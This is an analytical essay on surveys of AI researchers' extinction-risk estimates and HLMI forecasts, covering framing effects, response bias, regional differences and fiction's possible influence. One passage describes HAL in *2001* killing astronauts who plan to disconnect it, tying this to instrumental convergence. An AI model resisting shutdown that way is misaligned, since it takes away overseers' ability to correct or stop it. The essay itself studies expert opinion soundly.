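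Selection could affect the surveys as well as the field. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argued that the 2023 ESPAI may have been biased towards an alarmist view. If people who think about extinction are more willing to answer questions about it, a survey will overrepresent researchers who are both well informed and worried. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust its methods were. The 2023 invitations described the subject only vaguely, to avoid attracting worried researchers, and the team offered every participant $50. It checked for signs of response bias and found none large enough to change the results much.

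Some selection may work in the other direction. Portfolio reports that the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts draws its sample. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* therefore describes people who publish at top venues, who may differ from those who build the most advanced systems.

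Learning and selection probably both contribute, and they can reinforce each other when a worried student reads about AI safety, becomes more worried and takes a job in the field. Experimenters could measure the effect of learning by teaching the main arguments to randomly chosen researchers and comparing their risk estimates six months later with those of colleagues who weren't taught them.

### Did fiction shape researchers' careers?

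The evidence that fiction influenced researchers over the longer term is mostly testimony, such as Yudkowsky's account of arguing from a Vinge novel or Huang's remark that many in his industry grew up with science fiction. Pintér adds that Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are documented science fiction fans, and thinks this has affected their investments in space travel and Musk's work on AI and brain implants. He also suggests that if the present resembles science fiction, one reason may be that people who grew up on it are building the technology.

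Testimony can show that a person read certain books and considers them important, but not what she would have done without them. Many teenagers who loved *Star Trek* went into unrelated careers. A child with a talent for computers might seek out stories about robots and later study AI, in which case the talent explains both. To estimate the effect of science fiction on careers, we would at least need to know how much of it AI researchers read when young compared with similar people who chose other subjects.

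People's recollections of what influenced them may also overstate or understate the role of fiction. A famous researcher describing her childhood to a journalist might mention a robot novel because it makes a better story than a scholarship or a persuasive supervisor, but she might leave it out of a technical paper. Pintér describes a survey of 194 employees by Francesca Zoccarato and colleagues (2024), who found that many people do not consider science fiction a legitimate source of ideas at work. Researchers who share that attitude may underreport science fiction's influence on them.

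In the only study in Pintér's review that tested films on future engineers, Ardra Kumar and S. Rukmini (2024) surveyed 128 engineering students who had watched science-fiction films and read an article about human–robot interaction. Nearly half thought a technological takeover was realistic, and 77% expected mechanisation to transform the world by 2030. But as Pintér points out, nobody knows what the students thought beforehand. The study also had no comparison group, so the students might have given the same answers after watching an unrelated film. It didn't measure how probable they thought a takeover was.

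AI experts do not seem to take films about AI as forecasts. Pintér cites a 2015 exercise by David Shultz in which experts scored the realism of the best-known AI films from one to ten. The scores varied but were mostly low. This is consistent with the idea that the films don't influence experts, but also with Yudkowsky's claim that a film can influence people who don't believe it.

### Fiction in papers and products

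References to fiction in research papers are a more objective measure than researchers' memories. Omar Mubin and colleagues (2019) searched the computing literature for 18 popular fictional robots and found 121 mentions in 102 papers. The mentions were more common in philosophical papers than in technical ones, and dystopian themes were more common than utopian ones. So fiction reaches researchers' published work, particularly discussions of what machines might mean for society.

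Counting references to fictional AI shows that researchers notice these stories, but not that the stories change their views. An author may mention HAL as a joke, as an illustration or as an example of what the public gets wrong. The references may be concentrated in philosophical papers simply because a paper about future machines has few real examples to use, while a paper about faster training has plenty. But counting names also misses any influence that leaves no reference. For example, engineers use the word "robot" every day without thinking of the 1920 Karel Čapek play it comes from.

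Designers may borrow from films more directly. Nathan Shedroff and Chris Noessel (2012) spent five years analysing the screens and controls in science-fiction films and television series. According to Pintér, they argue that these fictional devices can inspire developers, shape what users expect, show a technology in its social setting and suggest new approaches to design. However, they did not observe designers at work, and they also think that the devices reflect how developers already see technology. If a later product resembles something in a film, its designers could therefore have copied the film, or they and the filmmakers could have drawn on the same ideas.

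When scientists and storytellers work together, it is harder to tell which group influences the other. Pintér describes a project in which Andrew Dana Hudson and colleagues (2021) analysed nearly a hundred short stories, interviewed experts and held a workshop for engineers and science-fiction writers. They wanted a list of themes for near-term AI that went beyond killer robots. Hirotaka Osawa and colleagues (2022) had experts and writers classify 115 fictional AI systems, partly to help robot developers understand how society might react. Both projects involved experts and writers, but neither measured whether anyone's risk estimate changed.

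The best-known exchange took place during the making of *2001*, when Stanley Kubrick consulted Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, and I. J. Good, the mathematician who had argued in 1965 that a machine smarter than people could design even smarter ones. Arthur C. Clarke's novel credits the two men with a fictional breakthrough that made HAL possible. In the film, HAL kills astronauts who plan to disconnect it, which is close to what safety researchers now call instrumental convergence. A researcher who worries about a machine that resists being switched off may have got the idea from the film, from a technical argument, or from a colleague familiar with both.

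## How much do experts' answers depend on how the question is put?

Surveys record AI researchers' worries only as answers to particular questions, and changing the wording can change the answers a great deal. The best evidence comes from ESPAI, in which AI Impacts randomly assigns researchers different versions of the same question, making it possible to test whether the wording causes differences in their answers. Most of the answers are probabilities or dates rather than ratings of concern.

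For the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked, and received 2,778 responses (15%). In a small pilot, the $50 payment had made researchers much more likely to respond. The response rate was about 4% for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey and, according to Portfolio, 10% for the December 2024 ESPAI.

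AI Impacts gave most respondents a random subset of the questions, which kept the survey to about 16 minutes and turned parts of it into experiments.

### Dates that move by decades

AI Impacts used two versions of the question of when HLMI would become feasible. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves and found when the average reached 50%.

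The forecast was 17 years when experts were given probabilities and asked for dates, but 34 years when they were given dates and asked for probabilities. The 2016 and 2022 surveys showed the same pattern, so chance is an unlikely explanation. This 17-year gap is also larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023.

Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate. The gap may arise partly because asking when the chance will reach 90% implies that it will. Sceptics could type "never", and some did, but the question encourages them to name a year. Someone asked about fixed dates can express doubt by giving low probabilities.

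An even larger gap appeared when AI Impacts asked about occupations instead of tasks. HLMI means that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation of labour means the same for every occupation. Occupations seem to be made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than HLMI. Yet the 2023 forecast was a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116, about 70 years later. In the 2024 survey the difference was still 56 years, according to Portfolio.

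If the two questions describe the same event, the gap between the answers is a very large framing effect. But only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption, so some of the delay in answers to the other question could reflect fears of war or collapse. Respondents may also have thought about when employers would adopt the machines, although both questions included an instruction to consider only feasibility.

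Grace and colleagues also suggest that "occupation" may have made people think of physical work, which robots still do badly. The written answers give some reason to doubt this. The occupations respondents most often named as likely to be among the last automated were in computing or mathematics (91 answers), science (77) and healthcare (56).

The order of the questions could matter too. Respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one at a time before estimating the date of full automation. Thinking through a surgeon's day may bring to mind difficulties that the phrase "every task" does not. If so, concrete detail made experts more cautious about AI's progress, the opposite of what people usually accuse films of doing.

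Another estimate from the survey is closer to the HLMI date. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues projected when respondents' own areas of AI would reach human level, based on their judgements of how far those areas had already come. The median was 19 years, compared with 24 for HLMI and 93 for full automation. This doesn't show that the HLMI date is right, because one area of AI is much narrower than all human tasks. To find out how much of the gap between the HLMI and full automation dates is due to framing alone, AI Impacts could ask a random half of respondents about the four occupations before asking them about HLMI, and give everyone the same instruction about disruption.

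### Four ways of asking about extinction

Estimates of catastrophe varied less. Every respondent received a question about the long-run impact of HLMI, and nearly all then answered one of three randomly assigned questions about extinction.

| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
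| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The long-run impact of HLMI is extremely bad, for example human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

*Probabilities given in the 2023 ESPAI. From Grace and colleagues.*

Depending on which of the three extinction questions they received, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk at 10% or more, so a journalist could truthfully report either two-fifths or half of researchers. AI Impacts describes the result as robust because the median was at least 5% on every question, which is a fair claim about the median.

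A catastrophe caused by loss of control is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI, so it can't be more probable than all kinds together. Yet researchers who were asked about loss of control gave a mean estimate 3.2 percentage points higher (compare the first and third rows). The difference is about 2.7 standard errors from zero, so chance is unlikely to explain it. In 2022 the difference was 4.8 points in the same direction, but each group had only about 150 people, so it could have been due to chance.

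Psychologists call this pattern the conjunction fallacy. People often judge a detailed scenario to be more probable than a general one that includes it, because the detail makes it easier to imagine. This comparison is the closest ESPAI comes to testing how a story affects AI researchers' estimates, because "inability to control", though only a phrase, gives a cause and suggests a plot.

Some respondents, however, may have read the third question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans lost control of AI. That probability could reasonably be higher than the overall risk, so these respondents would have made no error. AI Impacts could check this by asking people to explain their answers aloud, as it does when testing new questions.

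The mean was also lower when researchers had to divide 100% among five possible impacts of HLMI, from extremely good to extremely bad. One might expect a higher mean, since the question assumes that HLMI exists and "extremely bad" could include outcomes other than extinction. Having to leave room for good outcomes may have kept the answers down, but this can't be the whole explanation, because in 2022 the same question produced a mean of 14%, close to the 15.7% for the first question in the table.

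Differences in wording also make it risky to compare one survey with another. Before the talk at Harvard, Kestin and Soares asked the audience an adapted version of the first question. The median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with 5% for the researchers. The main reason is probably that people chose to attend. But Kestin and Soares had also added the word "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space and asked more than two years later, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the audience.

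### Can the answer format change an estimate a millionfold?

The largest effect of wording on estimates of AI risk appeared among college graduates. In 2023, Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute found that graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how they were asked. According to AI Impacts, for the low estimates, people first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X".

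Six orders of magnitude is a factor of a million, which would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million. This is a shift of about 20 of Yudkowsky's bits of evidence, whereas moving from 5% to 10% takes about one. The examples and the answer format changed together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. It also doesn't show which estimate is better, because the lightning example may have pulled people towards tiny numbers, and a request for a percentage may equally pull them towards whole numbers between 0 and 100.

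Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment with AI researchers. In October 2025, AI Impacts knew of only one observation of the effect, and it gave several reasons to think that ESPAI's respondents would behave differently. A researcher who believed that the risk was one in a million would round it to 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many others answered 10% or more, and they are unlikely to have meant a tiny risk either.

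These arguments are good if researchers already have a definite number in mind and merely report it badly. They are weaker if researchers work out a number only when asked, because then there is no existing number to round, and a different question format could produce a different belief.

Grace and colleagues also argue that people who have thought a lot about AI risk would have come across other unlikely dangers by now and lowered their estimates. Yet these people gave somewhat higher estimates, with a median of 9% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% among those who had thought about the subject little or very little. But Grace and colleagues acknowledge that people may have thought a lot about AI risk because they were already worried about it.

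The preprint also reports a much larger difference on the question about HLMI's impact, where 71% of those who had thought a lot, and 34% of those who had thought little, put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. This must be a mistake, or at least a mislabelled figure, because the preprint also gives a median of 5% for both groups on the same question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%.

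Some changes in wording have little effect on experts' answers. AI Impacts asked 1,329 respondents how much society should prioritise AI safety research, and gave a random subset a definition with one extra example, research on bias in AI models. Answers to the two versions differed by only 0.03 standard deviations, even though the example might have appealed to researchers who care about present harms and are put off by talk of extinction. The sample was large enough to make a difference of more than about 0.15 unlikely. The question measured priority, though, and its five-point scale gave answers less room to vary than an open request for a probability would.

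None of these experiments used the same questions for experts and the public, so they can't show which group is more sensitive to wording. Researchers' technical training might help, since they work with probabilities every day, but they still put full automation 70 years after HLMI.

### Does the questionnaire promote an alarming answer?

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built, which not every researcher accepts, and he thought almost any answer to these could support an alarming conclusion. He also doubted that most respondents were doing a careful risk analysis, since nobody asked them to justify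 their numbers.

Dietterich's point about assuming that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive applies to only one of the four questions on catastrophe. The widely reported 5% came from a question about "future AI advances" that made no such assumption. The question that did make it produced the lowest mean of the four, so the assumption doesn't seem to have inflated the estimates. His complaint fits the date forecasts better, because experts gave earlier dates when the question assumed HLMI would arrive.

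Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam who took part in the survey and later regretted it, objected that the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. His complaint about clarity is reasonable, but the question that named a mechanism, loss of control, produced higher estimates, so more detail would not necessarily have made the results less alarming.

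AI Impacts replies that the survey covers much more than extinction. Half the respondents rated ordinary dangers such as misinformation and inequality before extinction was mentioned. Their answers suggest that the questionnaire did not steer everyone towards science-fiction scenarios, since 86% thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario. Portfolio reports that in the 2024 survey the figure was 83% for false information and 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals. These questions measured concern, which may reflect how likely people think a scenario is, how bad they think it would be, or both.

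Every ESPAI respondent had already seen "human extinction" given as an example of an extremely bad outcome before reaching the questions about its probability near the end. The survey has no comparison group that first met the subject in those questions, so it can't rule out that the earlier mention affected the later answers. AI Impacts has published the anonymised responses, so anyone could run a related test by checking whether people who rated the ordinary dangers first gave lower estimates of the probability of extinction than those who did not.

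Refusals like Dietterich's could also create a selection effect, if other sceptics dislike the questions too. AI Impacts replies that 95% of those who started the survey finished it, and that respondents answered an average of 96% of the ordinary questions they saw. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped a question had been among the least concerned, the median risk estimate would still have been 5%.

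About 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. In the most extreme case, all of them would have put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Including them would then lower the share of researchers who put it at 5% or more from 58% to about 49%, and the median to just below 5%. Sceptics who left at that stage therefore could not have changed the result much.

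Because 85% of invited researchers did not respond, the true share who would give at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 9%, if none of the non-respondents would, to 94%, if all of them would. To judge how non-respondents differed from respondents, AI Impacts looked up public information about 589 non-respondents and 369 respondents. People in industry were 61% as likely to respond as researchers overall, women were 66% as likely, and people with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely.

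Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, had guessed that junior researchers would be overrepresented, and the citation figure fits that. But most of these characteristics had little connection with people's forecasts, with two exceptions. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Where people had studied also mattered, but that would if anything have made the reported risk too low. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors might rank the dangers differently. Checking for differences between respondents and non-respondents can't correct for leaving people off the invitation list.

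Expert surveys may also overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field's potential, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods. These researchers might expect HLMI sooner without expecting it to be harmful, so the same bias could make forecast dates too early and risk estimates too low.

The strongest reply from AI Impacts is that the median extinction estimate was also 5% among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. People with so little interest in AI risk seem unlikely to have taken part in order to promote it, so activists are probably not responsible for the headline figure.

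However, this reply makes Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis harder to dismiss. The answers that counted as little thought included "I can't remember thinking about this." A researcher who chooses that answer and then gives a 5% chance of human extinction must have come up with the figure in a minute or two. She may have reasoned sensibly from what she knows about AI, or picked a small round number because that seemed to be the kind of answer expected. Katja Grace defends the survey by arguing that it shows how many researchers take the risk seriously, and that policymakers have to rely on rough guesses when nothing better exists. That seems right, but it justifies asking the question more than it supports the precise answers.

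### Could a story move the same numbers?

If researchers work out their estimates on the spot, they will use whatever comes to mind, which may include a film or a news story. This is how Yudkowsky thought fiction would influence people who don't believe it. Answers that change with how the question is put therefore make it more plausible that stories affect experts' risk estimates.

The wording experiments could not have detected an effect of stories about AI. AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, so the researchers who received each one had, on average, seen the same films and followed the same news. Any influence of those stories would cancel out when the versions are compared. The gap between 17 years to HLMI in one version and 34 in the other could have appeared even if no researcher had heard of HAL or Skynet.

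Sensitivity to wording is also different from sensitivity to stories. The largest effects came from asking for a date instead of a probability, or for odds instead of a percentage, and neither change introduces a story. A researcher who is confused by odds might be unaffected by a film about AI. Another might answer every version of a question the same way because a novel convinced her at fifteen, so consistent answers would not prove that stories had no influence on her.

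AI Impacts could test this directly by showing each respondent either an alarming or a neutral text, as in the study proposed earlier, just before the extinction question. With groups as large as those that received the first and third questions in the table, it could reliably detect a difference in means of about three percentage points, roughly the difference associated with the words "inability to control".

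## Does national background affect expert estimates?

The largest known difference between AI researchers from different regions is in their forecasts of when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) surveyed 352 researchers in the spring of 2016, all of whom had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences. Those with first degrees from Asia gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 30 years, compared with 74 years for those with first degrees from North America. The gap was similar between the two countries with the most respondents, at 28 years for China and 76 for the United States.

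The gap doesn't seem to come from differences in age or academic standing. Grace and colleagues ran a regression, which estimates how each characteristic relates to the forecasts while holding the others fixed, and found a link with region but no detectable link with seniority or citations. North American graduates expected HLMI to take about 2.9 times as long as Asian graduates did (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 4.3), and European graduates expected it to take about 1.7 times as long as Asian graduates did (1.1 to 2.6). The difference between North American and Asian graduates was larger than the effect of asking for probabilities at fixed dates instead of dates for fixed probabilities, which made the expected wait about 1.4 times as long.

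The same survey asked when machines would be able to take over particular jobs.

| Job | Asia | Europe | North America |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 13 | 11 |
| Shop assistant | 10 | 19 | 20 |
| Surgeon | 31 | 46 | 41 |
| AI researcher | 109 | 80 | 124 |
| All occupations | 104 | 131 | 169 |

*Years from 2016 until machines have a 50% chance of being able to do each job better and more cheaply than people, by region of first degree. From Grace and colleagues.*

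Asian graduates gave earlier dates than North Americans for every job, but the gap was only about five months for truck drivers and ten years for shop assistants. Self-driving cars were already on public roads in 2016, so researchers everywhere had similar evidence about driving. If optimistic stories had simply made Asian graduates expect faster progress, their date for truck drivers should have been clearly earlier too. Europeans expected machines to replace AI researchers almost 30 years sooner than Asian graduates did, which doesn't fit a simple contrast between East and West.

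These job forecasts are imprecise, however. Only 97 people answered the question about all occupations, roughly 25 to 30 from each of the three regions. The Asian graduates' date for AI researchers is later than their date for all occupations, which is impossible because AI research is an occupation.

### Has the gap closed?

In the 2023 ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that Asian graduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 44-year gap found in 2016, which was between Asian graduates and North Americans, who gave the latest dates. The 2023 comparison group also included Europeans, whose forecasts in 2016 fell in between, so the two figures don't show that the gap shrank by three-quarters.

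A rough calculation from the 2016 regression and the number of respondents from each region suggests that combining everyone outside Asia into one group would have reduced that year's gap from 44 years to about 25.

The combined forecast also fell, from 45 years in 2016 to 24 in 2023, which left less room for people to disagree by decades. The gap shrank much less in proportion. Under the same rough assumptions, respondents from outside Asia expected to wait nearly twice as long as Asian graduates in 2016 and about 1.6 times as long in 2023. Given the small 2016 sample, the proportional gap may not have narrowed at all.

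The later survey also drew on six publication venues instead of two. This probably made little difference, because the 2023 respondents who had published at the original two conferences held much the same opinions as the rest.

### Do researchers from Asia see less danger?

The 2023 survey asked about risk separately from the arrival date of HLMI. On its questions about human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, the median answer was 10% among Asian graduates and 5% among both North American and European graduates. Asian graduates were nonetheless more hopeful about what HLMI would bring in general.

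| First degree | Extremely good | Good on balance | Neutral | Bad on balance | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia | 15% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| North America | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |
| Elsewhere | 10% | 25% | 20% | 17.5% | 5% |

*Median probabilities for the long-run impact of HLMI in the 2023 ESPAI. Because these are medians, the rows do not add up to 100%. From Grace and colleagues.*

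In these results, optimism about good outcomes went with equal or higher estimates of how likely the worst ones were. This counts against the idea that cheerful stories about AI make researchers from Asia complacent about catastrophe. The stories could still have had some effect, since nobody knows how the same researchers would have answered without them.

The difference in expected timing may explain the difference in risk estimates. The table's question assumes that HLMI will exist, and the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every group. The extinction questions don't make that assumption, so a researcher who doubts that very advanced AI will ever be built should give a lower answer to them, even if she thinks it would be as dangerous as her colleagues do. Asian graduates expect HLMI sooner, so they would have less reason to lower their answers. AI Impacts could test this explanation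 by comparing the risk estimates of respondents from different regions who gave similar dates for HLMI.

Because people favour round numbers, the difference between regional medians is as easy to overstate as the doubling between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Grace and colleagues did not publish regional means or margins of error for this comparison. Answers varied much more between individual researchers than between regions. The middle half of answers to the general extinction question spanned 19 percentage points.

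Expert opinions can differ widely within one small region. According to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, the Swedish daily Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60% to 80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said nobody knows enough to estimate it.

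The three professors are from the same country as many of the sceptics, but they also have a university and a discipline in common. Their agreement could come from conversations with one another, similar training or how the newspaper chose its experts. The poll of 50 people is too small to separate these explanations, but it shows that people who grew up with similar national stories can give different risk estimates.

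Regional differences can also affect a survey's headline figure without anyone changing their mind. Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 ESPAI, 51% of respondents put the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more when the three versions of the question were combined. This is barely more than half, so if Asian graduates still gave higher estimates than others, a sample with slightly fewer of them could have had a median below 10%.

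Differences in response rates have less effect on the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). In 2023, researchers in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as researchers overall. Even if 40% of those invited had been in Asia, and all of that 40% had studied there, correcting for this would make the forecast less than a year earlier.

### What have Chinese scientists said?

Several prominent Chinese scientists have publicly endorsed warnings of AI catastrophe. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University both signed the 2023 statement that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority. That July, Zeng told the United Nations Security Council that AI carries a risk of human extinction. Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of computer science's highest honour, the Turing Award, also co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid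 Progress* (*Science*, 2024) with Hinton and other Western researchers.

These statements show that some leading Chinese scientists consider the danger serious enough to want governments to act, and that worry about extinction isn't confined to people who grew up in the West. They don't give probability estimates. Because the signatories chose to sign, the statements also don't show what a typical Chinese researcher thinks.

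### Could national stories explain the differences?

A popular explanation for regional differences is that intelligent machines rebel in Western stories, as HAL and Skynet do, while in Japanese stories they are friends and helpers, such as Astro Boy, the robot child Osamu Tezuka introduced in a 1950s comic. People who extend this explanation to China usually cite Confucian, Daoist and Buddhist thought, which they say separates people less sharply from the rest of nature.

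*Imagining AI* (2023), edited by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, collects research on many of these traditions. Such research can show which stories circulate in a country and how writers, engineers and officials use them. But to show that the stories change risk estimates, researchers would also have to measure who had absorbed them and compare those people's estimates with other people's.

Survey evidence gives some reason to doubt the stereotype that Japanese people are especially fond of robots. Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007) compared people from seven countries in *The Influence of People's Culture and Prior Experiences with Aibo on Their Attitude towards Robots*. Contrary to what they had expected, the Japanese participants were not especially positive about robots, and the Americans were the least negative. The participants were not AI researchers and the questionnaire measured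 attitudes, so the study is not evidence about experts' risk estimates.

Public optimism about AI varies greatly between countries. In a 28-country Ipsos poll published in January 2022, 78% of Chinese respondents agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 35% of Americans. Sampling may explain part of this gap, because Ipsos's online samples in countries such as China are more urban and educated than the general population. The question was also about everyday products, and a person might like a translation app and still fear a machine takeover. Similarly, Asian graduates in ESPAI expected more good from HLMI but gave extinction a higher probability.

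If both the Chinese public and Chinese researchers are more optimistic than their American counterparts, the reason could be a shared culture, but it could also be a shared economy, government or news system. ESPAI's regional results can't isolate the effect of culture either, because a first degree in Asia is a very crude measure of which stories someone knows. A student in Beijing or Seoul could easily have watched *The Terminator*. The "Asia" category also combines China, India, Japan and South Korea, whose literature, films and politics differ widely.

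### Other explanations

Economic experience could explain the earlier dates. Someone who grew up in China between 1985 and 2005 saw cities, incomes and technology change faster than almost anyone in North America, and might reasonably expect equally large changes in the next few decades. This would also fit the higher probabilities that Asian graduates gave to good outcomes. But this explanation has the same problem as the one based on stories, because it also seems to predict an earlier date for truck drivers.

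Estimates from Japanese researchers could help show whether stories or economic experience matters more. Japan is the usual example of a country with friendly robot stories, but its economy has grown slowly since the early 1990s. If stories matter more, younger Japanese researchers should give early dates for HLMI, as Chinese researchers did in 2016. If economic experience matters more, their dates should be closer to those of Europeans or Americans. Comparing all Asian graduates with everyone else can't test this, so a survey would need enough Japanese researchers to analyse them separately.

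Trust in government is less likely to explain the dates, since ESPAI asks about feasibility, not adoption. But it could affect views of danger, because a researcher who expects the state to control a risky technology may consider bad outcomes less probable. That would fit the Asian graduates' lower median for outcomes that are bad on balance, but not their higher median for extinction.

Researchers' specialties may also differ by region. Someone who works on image recognition and has seen it improve every year might expect HLMI sooner than someone who works on mathematical theory. The 2016 regression did not include research area, so it can't show whether differences in specialty explain part of the regional gap.

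Migration makes any of these explanations harder to test. Grace and colleagues used the place of the first degree to approximate country of origin, but many of their Asian respondents had since moved elsewhere to study or work. People who move abroad for a doctorate in machine learning probably expect more from the field than classmates who chose another career. This selection effect could lead them to forecast earlier dates even if their upbringing had no influence.

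If the stories people hear in childhood have a lasting effect, Chinese graduates who now work in California should give estimates much like those of graduates who stayed in China. If colleagues and current news matter more, the emigrants' estimates should have moved towards those of American researchers. This comparison couldn't prove either account, because researchers who emigrate differ from those who stay, but surveying the same people before and several years after they move would make it much stronger.

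Researchers from some countries may avoid extreme answers more than those from others. A researcher who shifts every probability towards 50% would report an extinction risk above 5% when she believes it is 5%. She would also overstate a low probability of HLMI within 20 years, so she would seem to expect HLMI sooner than she does. People answering in a second language may also understand terms such as "feasible" or "disempowerment" differently.

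AI Impacts could test for this habit by comparing answers to the two versions of the HLMI question. Shading probabilities towards the middle would affect people asked for probabilities, but not those asked for dates. If the regional gap were much larger in the first group, response style would be a likely cause. Response style can't affect all answers equally, because the median probability of an extremely bad outcome from HLMI was 5% in every region. Language or response style alone also seems unlikely to explain the difference between 74 years and 30.

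There is little direct evidence for any of these explanations, and several could be true together. The explanation based on national stories is no better supported than the others, since ESPAI did not measure which stories respondents knew. It fits the extinction estimates particularly badly, because the group that supposedly grew up with stories about friendlier machines gave the higher median.

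### How few non-Western experts take part

About 30% of respondents to the 2016 survey had taken their first degree in Asia, so ESPAI data can at least be used to compare regions, which is often impossible with surveys of AI risk specialists. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of harm in late 2025. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer the same questions over several rounds and see the group's earlier answers before revising their own.

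Assuming organisations and governments adopted no additional safeguards, the panel's experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. That is far less severe than extinction, so these figures aren't comparable to ESPAI's 5% or 10%.

| Region | Experts | Share |
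|---|---|---|
| North America | 91 | 43% |
| Europe | 76 | 36% |
| Asia | 17 | 8% |
| Oceania | 15 | 7% |
| Middle East | 6 | 3% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 3 | 1% |
| Africa | 2 | 1% |
| Other | 1 | under 1% |

*Experts in the Delphi study with a recorded region. From Saeri and colleagues.*

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that 79% of the sample came from North America or Europe, but this share covers only the 211 experts whose region they recorded. Depending on where the other 61 came from, the share for the whole panel could be anywhere from 61% to 84%. Some specialists from China took part, since the paper's co-authors, many of whom served on the panel, include researchers at Tsinghua University and the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI.

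The recruitment method helps explain the imbalance. Saeri and colleagues invited people from a database of conference attendees, authors and professional contacts, and asked participants to nominate colleagues. They also accepted open applications and approached people through professional networks. Most people's colleagues work in the same region as they do, so nominations tend to reproduce any initial imbalance. Applicants needed at least two years of work on AI risk or three substantial contributions to the field, which favours countries where such jobs already exist.

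The study included 17 experts from Asia and 91 from North America, so it could reliably detect a difference between the two regions only if the difference was at least 0.74 standard deviations. Comparisons on individual risks are even less sensitive, because participants rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise. About 120 people rated dangerous AI capabilities. If the regional proportions were the same as in the full sample, about ten of them came from Asia, and the smallest reliably detectable difference would be nearly one standard deviation.

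The Delphi method could also have reduced any regional difference. Before the second and third rounds, participants saw charts of the whole panel's answers and written comments. Because the panel was mostly Western, an expert in Asia who moved towards its average would have moved towards a mostly Western estimate. Saeri and colleagues kept the answers anonymous, which reduces the pressure to agree with famous participants, but people may still revise an estimate after seeing that nearly everyone else disagreed. The first-round answers would therefore be a better place to look for regional differences than the final ones.

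Giving the Asian experts more weight would not solve the problem. If they put the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities ten percentage points above or below everyone else's estimate, raising their weight from 8% to 40% would shift the panel's average of 21.5% by only about three points. But roughly ten people would then account for two-fifths of that average. A study would need about 390 experts from each region to detect a regional difference of 0.2 standard deviations, which is 23 times the number from Asia known to have been on this panel.

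## Do stories change what policymakers think, or only what they notice?

Policymakers rarely state a risk estimate, so researchers have mostly measured whether stories about AI get policymakers' attention. Schiff and Schiff (*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, 2023) ran a field experiment with an AI think tank in late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. They emailed more than 7,300 US state legislative offices about AI policy and randomly assigned each office one of six messages.

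Some offices received an email with a narrative, others received one with expert information and a fact sheet, and a control group received one with only background on the think tank. Each kind of email came in two versions, one about technological competition and one about ethics. The competition narrative was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics narrative was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software. All the emails invited legislators to a webinar on AI.

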